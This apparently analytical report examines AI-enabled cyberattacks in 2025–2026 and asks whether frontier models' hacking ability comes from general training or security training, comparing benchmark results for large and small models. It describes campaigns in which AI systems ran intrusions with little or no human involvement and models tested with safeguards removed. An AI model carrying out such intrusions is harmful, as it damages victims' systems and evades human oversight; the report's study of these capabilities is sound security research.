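They also found that the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The ratings come from Anthropic's own scoring method, and better detection may explain some of the rise. The mix of techniques changed much less. Cases of searching a victim's system for user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool building fell by 12%. So by March 2026, attackers were moving slowly towards live operations.

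Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a faster change. In most of its cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the operation. One French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, tracked 42 organisations and got into at least 14. Anthropic found that state services, criminal gangs and individuals were all using the approach it had first described in GTG-1002. They no longer had to build their own scaffold, because free ones such as PentAGI do much of the same job. Here the software around the general model spread, while the model itself was already on sale.

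Anthropic describes these cases as the most notable it found, so they can't show how common such operations are. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step. Automation let attackers reach more victims with the same labour, but it did not make each breach worse.

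In the November 2025 issue of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported that attackers had gone beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying malware that calls on a model while it runs. A later example, PROMPTSPY, uses a general model for one small job inside a narrow program. It sends Gemini a description of the victim's phone screen and gets back instructions on where to tap.

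CyberInsider reports that by the second quarter of 2026, Google had found a criminal using a team of AI agents to steal login details on a large scale. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours, according to ITPro.

In November 2026, Google described what its analysts believe is the first attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system watched for security patches to widely used software, worked out which flaw each patch repaired, and wrote and used an exploit. The stolen data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. People had still set up the system, and its configuration file included instructions on where to enter the keys for the AI services.

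A year earlier, Claude's errors had forced GTG-1002's operators to check its work. The later system probably worked without such checks because its makers cared less about which victims they hit. If an exploit fails on one website, the system can try another. Google's analysts also noted that such tools leave plenty of evidence behind. Clumsy attempts are riskier for a spy who wants to get into one particular ministry and stay there unnoticed.

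### What the developers cannot see

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell closed models. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude. It counts only the attackers it catches, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques. Nobody receives a record when an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private machine. Developers' reports will therefore make closed models look more dominant among attackers than they are.

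Google can partly get round this because its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins on victims' systems. The fully automated attack that Google disclosed in November 2026 used both locally hosted and frontier models, and a developer watching only its own service would have seen at most the frontier models' part. But the traces left on a victim's systems rarely identify a model. Google's analysts could tell from the style of the code that AI had helped to write the login exploit of May 2026. They did not think the model was Gemini, and they did not name another.

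The bias also affects the comparison between general and narrow models. The downloaded models that researchers have identified in criminal products, GPT-J and Mixtral, are general too, so counting them would not change the comparison much. A specialised model that a state had trained for its own hackers could change it, but no outside developer would see that model being used. The threat reports are therefore good evidence that attackers rely heavily on general models, but not of how rarely they use specialised ones.

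## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5: did cyber ability come from general training?

In the 2025 espionage campaign, people had to check Claude's work because it sometimes invented findings. General models improved quickly after that. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use through ChatGPT, did about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests.

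Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview's cyber ability was an unintended byproduct of general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The rival explanation is that developers had begun training their models on security tasks. If Anthropic's explanation is right, any company that builds a good enough coding model will also have built one that is capable of cyberattacks, whether or not it meant to. If the ability came from security training, companies have more choice about whether their models gain it, but someone could also give the same training to a smaller and narrower model.

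### What Anthropic reported

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its cyber abilities. They argued that the same improvements make it better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. This is plausible, since fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require working out what the code does wrong.

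The evidence is a comparison of Mythos Preview with earlier models. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a public programme that fuzzes important open-source software. Each model gets one run at each of the projects' roughly 7,000 entry points. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model caused on a five-tier scale.

A tier 1 crash stops the program and may reveal a flaw, but it gives the attacker no control. Tiers 2, 3 and 4 are increasingly severe crashes. At tier 5, called a control-flow hijack, the attacker decides which instructions the program runs next, and so can potentially make it do anything it has permission to do.

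| Worst crash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250–275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1, at tier 3 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many minor crashes as its predecessors. More importantly, it took control of fully patched programs, which the earlier models never did, though it succeeded in only ten of 7,000 runs.

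A second test started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded another 29 times.

Anthropic used a simple scaffold to find new flaws. It gave Mythos Preview a program's source code inside Claude Code, with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. A second copy of the model then checked whether the reported bug was real and worth attention. Anthropic had used the same scaffold with earlier models, so the improvement came from the model.

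Public benchmarks showed a similar jump in exploit development. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 41 old flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running code of its choice, on 21 of them. No other model did this with the standard scaffold, though one did so twice with a proprietary scaffold. On a set of 898 flaws, with two hours for each, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times.

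These tests show that the model's ability rose steeply within a few months, but not how Anthropic trained it. Both explanations are consistent with that rise.

### AISI's results, and a missing "if"

AISI tested both companies' models, so its results are the best for comparing them. It first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved partway through development) and later the stronger version that Anthropic had given its partners in April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the scores on expert-level puzzles. The results on "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack, come from several AISI tests.

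| Model | Expert puzzles solved | Complete runs of "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | — | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.5's lead over the early Mythos checkpoint on the puzzles is within the margin of error. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview on expert puzzles, which would put it slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. In that evaluation, Mythos Preview also completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

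Ten attempts are too few to show that the April checkpoint was better than the early one at "The Last Ones", since the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. But the April checkpoint was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The early checkpoint and GPT-5.5 had both got stuck in the simulation's office network, before reaching the industrial equipment.

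Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI also said models' cyber scores could soon rise again if models are getting better at attacks only because they are getting better at coding, reasoning and working alone. AISI did not say it had confirmed this explanation.

The Decoder reported that AISI saw cyberattack abilities as "increasingly emerging as a by-product" of general improvements and not as something developers had explicitly trained for. This dropped the "if" from AISI's statement, which presented a hypothesis about training as a finding and made AISI appear to independently confirm Anthropic's account. AISI's puzzles and simulated networks can't show which tasks a developer used to train a model, because they only measure what the finished model can do.

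### The rival explanation

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that succeeded more likely. It works best when a computer can score the attempts easily and reliably, as with mathematics problems that have known answers and programming tasks that have automatic tests.

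Hacking also suits this kind of training, because breaking into a program is hard but checking whether someone has done it is easy. A capture-the-flag puzzle has one correct answer, and a crash either happens or doesn't. Carlini and colleagues describe a standard tool that separates real memory errors from false ones so well that all 112 bugs Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox were genuine. Anthropic used the tool to check a finished model's work, but a developer could use the same kind of check to score attempts during training.

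Developers also had most of what they would need to train models in security. They had already built isolated computing environments for training coding agents, and they had security tests for judging whether a new model was dangerous. There is also plenty of open-source software to practise on. For a company that already trained models to fix bugs, adding security tasks would have been a small step.

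This training is much less suited to the open-ended parts of a criminal operation, such as extortion and money laundering, because a program can't easily score them. If developers did train on security tasks, the largest gains should be in finding and exploiting flaws, which most published tests also measure.

The argument for the rival explanation is circumstantial. Such training would have been easy and useful, but that doesn't show that Anthropic did it, and Anthropic has denied it. Because the denial includes the word "explicitly", it could mean either that Mythos Preview saw no security tasks during reinforcement learning or only that Anthropic never aimed for these particular abilities. In the second case, Anthropic's large collection of coding tasks may still have included some in which the model had to find or repair flaws.

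The two explanations may both be partly true. A model needs to be good at coding before it can learn much from security tasks, because reinforcement learning can't reward a model that never succeeds. General improvements might therefore have made models good enough that a modest amount of security training had a large effect.

### What each explanation predicts

| Question | If cyber ability is a byproduct | If security training was decisive |
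|---|---|---|
| Which other abilities should rise with it? | Coding and long independent work, by a similar amount | Few, or by much less |
| Which developers should reach it? | All that reach the same general level | Those that train on security tasks |
| Could a smaller model catch up? | Only as its general ability improves | Yes, with enough of the right training |
| Could a developer avoid it? | Only by giving up some coding ability | Yes, by leaving out the security tasks |

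GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks of Claude Mythos Preview, but this is weak evidence that cyber ability is a byproduct of general training. OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely and hire from the same small group of researchers, so if reinforcement learning on security tasks was an obvious next step for Anthropic, it was obvious for OpenAI too. GPT-5.5 would be much better evidence if OpenAI had said that it left such tasks out of training.

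A sudden jump doesn't show that Anthropic trained for exploits either. An exploit is often a long series of steps, any of which can ruin the attempt. Suppose an exploit needs twenty steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. Its chance of completing the exploit is

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.01.$$

If general improvements raise its success rate to 95% a step, the chance becomes

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

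The model is only about a fifth better at each step, but it completes thirty times as many exploits. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models can notice a mistake and try again. Still, they fit the general pattern of Anthropic's crash tests, in which minor crashes roughly doubled while cases of full control rose from zero to ten.

Mythos also improved between its two checkpoints, and AISI pointed out that later versions of the same model can noticeably change AISI's estimates without a new release. So some of the cyber ability probably came from late in development, when companies usually do reinforcement learning. That makes it less likely that the ability came only from training a bigger model on more text. But the improvement could have come from reinforcement learning on security tasks, on ordinary programming, or on both.

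### How big the jump was

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence on Mythos Preview two months after the announcement. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview's April checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

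This comparison also explains the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was special. Critics said GPT-5.5 had matched it, which was roughly true of the early checkpoint. Several older benchmarks were also too easy to separate the best models. On newer, harder ones, the April checkpoint was well ahead.

The review found a clear jump in models' ability to develop exploits, which most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index measure. A jump in their ability to find flaws was much less certain. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations securing software, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with the same model.

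Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and reported four others that were not real. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more problems, or more advanced ones, than those tools had. Curl is among the most heavily inspected programs in the world, though, so there may have been little left to find.

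XBOW, a company that tests software by attacking it, saw a larger improvement. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in XBOW's tests Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. XBOW also said that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. So Mythos Preview was probably better at finding flaws, but users of other models could make up much of the difference by running them for longer.

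A large gain in writing exploits and a smaller one in finding flaws fit the byproduct explanation fairly well. Earlier models could already read code and spot mistakes, but lacked the persistence to turn a mistake into a working attack. General gains in autonomy would help most with that. But training on exploit tasks would also improve exploit writing more than flaw finding, so the pattern is only weak evidence.

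XBOW also found that Mythos Preview was much better at detecting flaws than at some tasks that needed judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run. This fits the rival explanation a little better, because detection is easier to score automatically, but training on ordinary code could produce the same imbalance.

### Did general ability jump by as much?

The most direct public test is to compare how far ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was in hacking with how far ahead it was in other subjects. Raw scores don't work for this comparison. Mythos Preview produced about ninety times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.6, but a model that already solves 60% of a set of programming problems can't even double its score. Epoch AI's "months ahead of trend" is a better unit because it accounts for how fast each ability normally improves.

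Before Mythos Preview, cyber and programming ability had been rising at similar rates. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software engineering, it calculated a slightly shorter doubling time of 4.2 months, using results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. These similar rates are the best evidence for the byproduct explanation, though they concern models from before the jump.

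Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above AISI's cyber trend. When AISI added Mythos Preview to the software results, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4.0. Even a model well above the line can't much change a trend fitted to many models, so this small drop is weak evidence that programming improved much less than cyber ability. AISI's cyber puzzles had also become too easy to show exactly how far ahead the two models were. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest puzzles on every attempt.

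Anthropic's other published results showed large gains in programming and smaller ones in most other subjects. These results roughly fit the byproduct explanation if "general" mainly means programming and long independent work. They fit less well if it means ability in all subjects. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "general" in these different ways.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

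By the end of 2026, Mythos Preview no longer held the record. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company had rated "Critical", its highest cyber rating. With the right tools and access, a model with this rating can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Astra scored 100% on the set of 41 V8 flaws on which Mythos Preview had reached the highest level 21 times. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, reports that Astra solved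 86 of 226 difficult challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described "Zero Energy", a harder simulated network than "The Last Ones". AISI had deliberately left a way in for the model to find in its earlier simulations, but "Zero Energy" had no such route and had stronger security controls.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. These were the results:

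| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. This is a clear advance on the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people gave Claude a scaffold and existing attack programs.

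The test was still easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also arranged for the models to run without their cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' abilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

Falcon Internet reported on its company blog that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those second-hand figures are right, Astra barely improved on Sol's general score, yet it solved "Zero Energy" in every completed run, while Sol failed every time.

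That is some evidence against the byproduct explanation, but an index that averages many subjects could hide a large improvement in one of them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported significant advances in both cybersecurity and agentic coding (programming over many steps without help). If hacking ability depends mainly on agentic coding, the general index is the wrong comparison.

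OpenAI has disclosed more about a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* attributes the model's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws, to "its specialized training". So security training can improve an already very capable model, as the rival explanation requires. This doesn't show that Mythos Preview or Astra had such training. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, but does not mention whether OpenAI also trained it to carry out attacks.

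### How far the evidence can separate them

General improvement probably explains most of the long rise in cyber ability. Cyber and programming ability grew at nearly the same rate for more than a year, and general models from competing companies reached similar levels within weeks of each other. Programming skill probably contributed a good deal, since so much of hacking is reading and writing code.

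The extra seven months that Epoch AI found for Mythos Preview are much harder to explain. They could come from security training, or from general gains that made the model reliable enough to finish long exploits. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra has the same two possible causes. Public test scores can't distinguish the two, because either would produce a model that is suddenly much better at exploits and somewhat better at programming.

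Developers could help by publishing how much of their reinforcement learning used security tasks, including defensive ones. A better test would compare the same model trained with and without those tasks. No company has published that experiment for a frontier model, although the developer of Kimi K3 tried something related by leaving cyber material out of the model's training.

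## Small and specialised security models: how close they come to the largest ones

If extra security training explains much of Mythos Preview's skill, the same training might greatly improve a smaller model too. In 2026 several companies and researchers argued that small models were already close to the largest ones. Some had given small general models a narrow task inside a scaffold, while others had trained a model further on security work. How close the small models came depended heavily on how much of the job people or a larger model had already done.

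### AISLE's test

In April 2026, Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recognise flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Fort had a commercial interest in this finding because he founded AISLE, a company with its own system for finding and repairing software flaws.

His main example was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The flaw lets an attacker without a password take full control of any FreeBSD machine that shares files through a service called NFS. AISLE isolated the function that contained the flaw, told eight models what the function did and which values came from the network, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw with one request each and no tools.

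The smallest model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters (individual weights) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments). Some of the others were much larger. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters, though it uses 37 billion at a time.

A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system, was much harder to detect. Detecting it requires noticing that the program can misjudge which of two numbers is larger when they are very far apart. Only gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, explained the whole flaw, while Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, labelled the OpenBSD code secure.

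Fort calls this kind of ability "jagged" because the ranking of the models changes from task to task. Another test gave more than 25 models a short program that looked vulnerable to a common database attack but was safe. The small gpt-oss-20b answered correctly, unlike most of the larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception. However, the test was only one easy question, which AISLE first used in May 2025.

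### False alarms, and who points at the code

A model that reports a flaw in everything will never miss one. After Fort published his results, a reader named Chase Brower gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then gave both versions to seven models, in most cases three times each:

| Model | Correct on the flawed code | Correct on the repaired code |
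|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

The models were right in all 20 runs on the flawed code but in only 6 of 19 on the repaired code. So for most of them, the perfect score on the FreeBSD flaw is weak evidence that they understood it. Fort thinks the wording of the request probably encouraged them to find a flaw.

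Critics also objected that pointing a model at the right function is most of the work of finding a flaw. Fort accepts that his results are an upper bound on what the models could do alone, but replies that a well-designed scaffold would point them at the right function, and that cheap models can make up for lower intelligence by scanning everything. Some requests also contained hints, such as to consider "wraparound behavior", which is close to the answer for the OpenBSD flaw.

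Scanning a whole program is affordable. At gpt-oss-20b's price, reading 10,000 functions of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $2. But if only ten of those functions have flaws, a false-alarm rate of 5% on the other 9,990 would produce about 500 false reports along with the ten real ones. The false-alarm rate in AISLE's test was far higher, although that test used a repaired function, which is unusually hard to judge because it looks so much like the flawed one. Reading functions one at a time would also miss flaws that involve several parts of a program.

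False alarms wear out the volunteers who maintain open-source software, but they matter less to an attacker, who can discard any report that doesn't lead to a crash. However, causing a crash requires an input that reaches the flaw. AISLE never had the models run anything, so its tests don't show whether they could cause one.

AISLE asked models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which of the system's usual protections were missing. All the models it asked chose a suitable general technique, but none found Mythos Preview's way of delivering an attack that was too large for the available space. Several proposed plausible-looking alternatives, which AISLE did not test.

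### What AISLE's own record adds

AISLE's record on real software is much better than these tests suggest. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort distinguished the company's "toy experiments with tiny models" from its full system, which he said had found six unknown flaws in curl after Mythos Preview had scanned it. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* puts AISLE's total at more than 200 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. In one release of OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, AISLE received credit for five vulnerabilities and Anthropic for one.

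Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE's full system combines companies' proprietary models with open ones that AISLE has fine-tuned on its own security expertise, so the system is not itself a small model. AISLE's record is good evidence that a strong scaffold can rival Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but it is unclear how much of the work the small models do.

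The same caution applies to a second replication. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Vidoc Security revisited Anthropic's examples using an open coding agent with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both are large general models, so the replication helps test whether Mythos Preview was unique but provides little evidence about whether size matters.

### One small model, with and without help

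In *Position* (later revised under the title *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*), Riegler and Strümke (2026) measured the effect of the scaffold by changing the help the model received while keeping the model and the target the same. The model had 1.2 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop. The target was a program of about 260 lines in which they had planted nine flaws.

In the assisted condition, several copies of the model worked inside a scaffold that also contained fixed rules for spotting suspicious code, test inputs written by people, and a tool that recognises types of crash. The system found six of the nine flaws with three copies of the model, eight with five, and all nine with seven. The run with seven copies took about four minutes on a MacBook.

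In the autonomous condition, Riegler and Strümke removed the rules and the prepared inputs. The model could get credit for a flaw either by writing an input that made the program crash, which it did for none of the nine, or by citing the faulty line of code, which it did for two. It named the right type of flaw for only one of those two. It could not work out the sequence of commands that would reach a flaw, and some of its attempts contained the name of a value instead of the value itself.

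The score of nine out of nine is poor evidence about the model's ability. The scaffold started with eight prepared inputs, each aimed at one of the planted flaws, and the system recorded eight distinct crashes. The remaining flaw was probably the password written into the code, which does not cause a crash but could be flagged by the fixed rules. People who knew the answers had therefore supplied most of them, and the scaffold might have done just as well without a language model, a possibility that neither condition tests.

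Riegler and Strümke report other weaknesses. They improved the scaffold through five versions against the same small program, so it may do worse on other programs. An early version scored 100% because it was reading the answers from comments in the source code, a mistake they found and corrected.

### Do limits on one model buy time?

Riegler and Strümke argued from this experiment that restricting a model such as Mythos Preview delays particular exploits for particular products but does not limit the general class of ability. Attackers, they argued, can get that ability from a good scaffold and a model anyone can download.

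Results from a 260-line program with planted flaws can't support such a broad claim. Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in real software, but Riegler and Strümke didn't test their model on real software.

AgentFlow, another project they cite, is much better evidence. It searches automatically for better scaffolds, and with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 it reportedly found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome. Two were critical and let an attacker break out of the browser's protective sandbox; Google had publicly confirmed one of these at the time of writing. The search used 192 high-end chips for seven days, or about 32,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is roughly $65,000. A criminal gang could afford this, but the search takes far more computing power than a laptop has. Kimi K2.5 is also a far larger model, using 32 billion parameters at a time.

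Scaffolds also greatly affect the biggest models' performance. On a test of command-line work, publicly ranked scaffolds that all used Claude Opus 4.6 scored from about 20% to 80%.

Riegler and Strümke respond to the objection that restrictions still give defenders time by arguing that the ability has already spread. They point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on some of AISI's tests about a month later. This is a reasonable argument against relying on one company's restrictions, but it does not support the case for small models, because GPT-5.5 is also a large general model.

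A harder objection is that good scaffolds take expertise. Riegler and Strümke concede that theirs took months of work, and that an ordinary attacker with only the small model would have almost nothing. They reply that policy mainly concerns states and organised criminals, who can build their own scaffolds, and that anyone can download a scaffold once somebody publishes it. The second reply is stronger, since attackers were already using free scaffolds by 2026. The first is less convincing because a state that can build a good scaffold would presumably get even more out of it with a better model.

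The first version of the paper claimed that withholding a single model gives defenders no extra time to prepare. The revised version describes restrictions as "necessary but not, by themselves, a sufficient security mechanism". The revised claim fits the evidence much better, because the model found so little on its own.

### What security training added in 2025

Fine-tuning might give a small model some of the skill that a scaffold otherwise supplies. OpenAI tested this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It tried to make gpt-oss-120b as good at hacking as possible, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The test assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

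The training raised the model's score on professional-level security puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below that of o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time. On five simulated networks, four of them easy, neither o3 nor any version of the model completed the task without hints. Other ways of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points.

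Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model, gpt-oss-120b, wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Even after security training, it could not get through a simple network. The same model later gave the best answer in AISLE's OpenBSD test, where it was shown the code and explained a subtle flaw in it.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code on a private machine might accept that, because failed attempts there use only computing time. On a live network, hundreds of failures would probably expose the attacker. A weak model with many retries is therefore more useful for finding flaws than for moving through a victim's systems.

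The study probably underestimated what training can do, because the practice set had only 264 puzzles and no examples of unknown flaws in real software, and the scaffold was simple. It also covered only one model, from 2025. OpenAI's later security models gained more from training, although they started from much stronger general models.

### GPT-5.5-Cyber: more able, or only more willing?

A specialised model can score higher than a general one because it has more skill or because it refuses less. The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mostly in refusing less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes this version, the May preview, as "primarily trained to be more permissive" and not intended to bring a significant increase in ability. In one example, GPT-5.5 declined to try an exploit on a live server even for a verified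 security professional, while the preview agreed.

OpenAI released the full version to approved defenders in June, with training for greater ability as well. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in complex software and prove them | 63.1% | 69.8% |
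| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | 25.95% | 39.5% |

The gain was small on CyberGym, where GPT-5.5 had less room to improve. On ExploitGym, the specialised model produced about 50% more exploits than GPT-5.5. This pattern fits the idea that training works best on tasks that a computer can check and that the general model often fails. Some of the difference could also come from GPT-5.5 refusing tasks, but OpenAI did not report how many it declined.

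Anthropic's general model, Mythos 5, was close behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 83.8% on CyberGym, between OpenAI's two models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, it published separate figures for how often its models carry out requests for advanced attack work, such as getting around login checks. GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95.0% of the requests in the set, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 1.5% for the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure rose to 2.0% under the access given to approved defenders, which has fewer safeguards outside the model, so nearly all of its refusals came from its own training.

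The difference in ability was smaller and did not always favour the specialist. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on a harder test of exploiting Chrome's V8 engine with the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed with 600. Sol also did better at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter and less detailed reports. Extra training on some security tasks may therefore have made the model slightly worse at others.

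In August OpenAI judged that its specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, fell short of the company's "Critical" cyber rating, but the general GPT-6 Astra reached that rating in September. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November, introduces another specialised model, trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets.

All of these are large general models with extra training. They are evidence that specialisation can make an already very good model better, particularly at writing exploits. Microsoft's case is better evidence about small models.

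### Microsoft's small model and its larger partner

Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a coding model that the company fine-tuned for security. It has 137 billion parameters but uses only 5 billion at a time. Microsoft offers it to approved customers inside MDASH, its scaffold for finding and repairing flaws. When Microsoft replaced 80% of the models in MDASH with the new model, the system's CyberGym score rose from 88.4% to 95.95%.

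In *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, Suleyman and Gallot (2026) presented Microsoft's 96% score as a win over Mythos, Gemini and GPT, the best of which had scored 85.6%. They later clarified that the 96% counts any crash the system causes, including crashes from flaws other than the one in the test. MDASH scores 90.4% if at least one of its attempts has to trigger a known flaw from the test, and 86.3% if it must choose a single attempt to submit. That last score would put it about level with GPT-5.5-Cyber working alone, if OpenAI counted the same way.

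The small model reached even that score only in combination with GPT-5.4, a general model. The small model handles up to 90% of the tasks, and MDASH sends the hardest 10% to GPT-5.4. Suleyman and Gallot say this costs 50% less than Microsoft's best previous combination of models. A defender with millions of lines of code to scan may value that saving more than a few extra points on a benchmark.

Microsoft also tested the model alone, with a simple scaffold. It scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which tests how well a model exploits real flaws in web applications. It scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, which cover browsers, ordinary programs and the kernel (the core of an operating system). GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, which suggests a large gap between the two models in exploit writing.

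The gap may be partly due to the model refusing tasks it could do. Microsoft trained the model not to carry out offensive tasks and left its safety training in place for these tests, but did not report how many tasks the model refused. The CVEBench result means that the model did not refuse every request to exploit something, but the zeros could mean either that it can't write harder exploits or that it refuses to. An attacker with the model's weights might be able to undo the refusals, but Microsoft has not released the weights.

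### Where specialisation closes the gap

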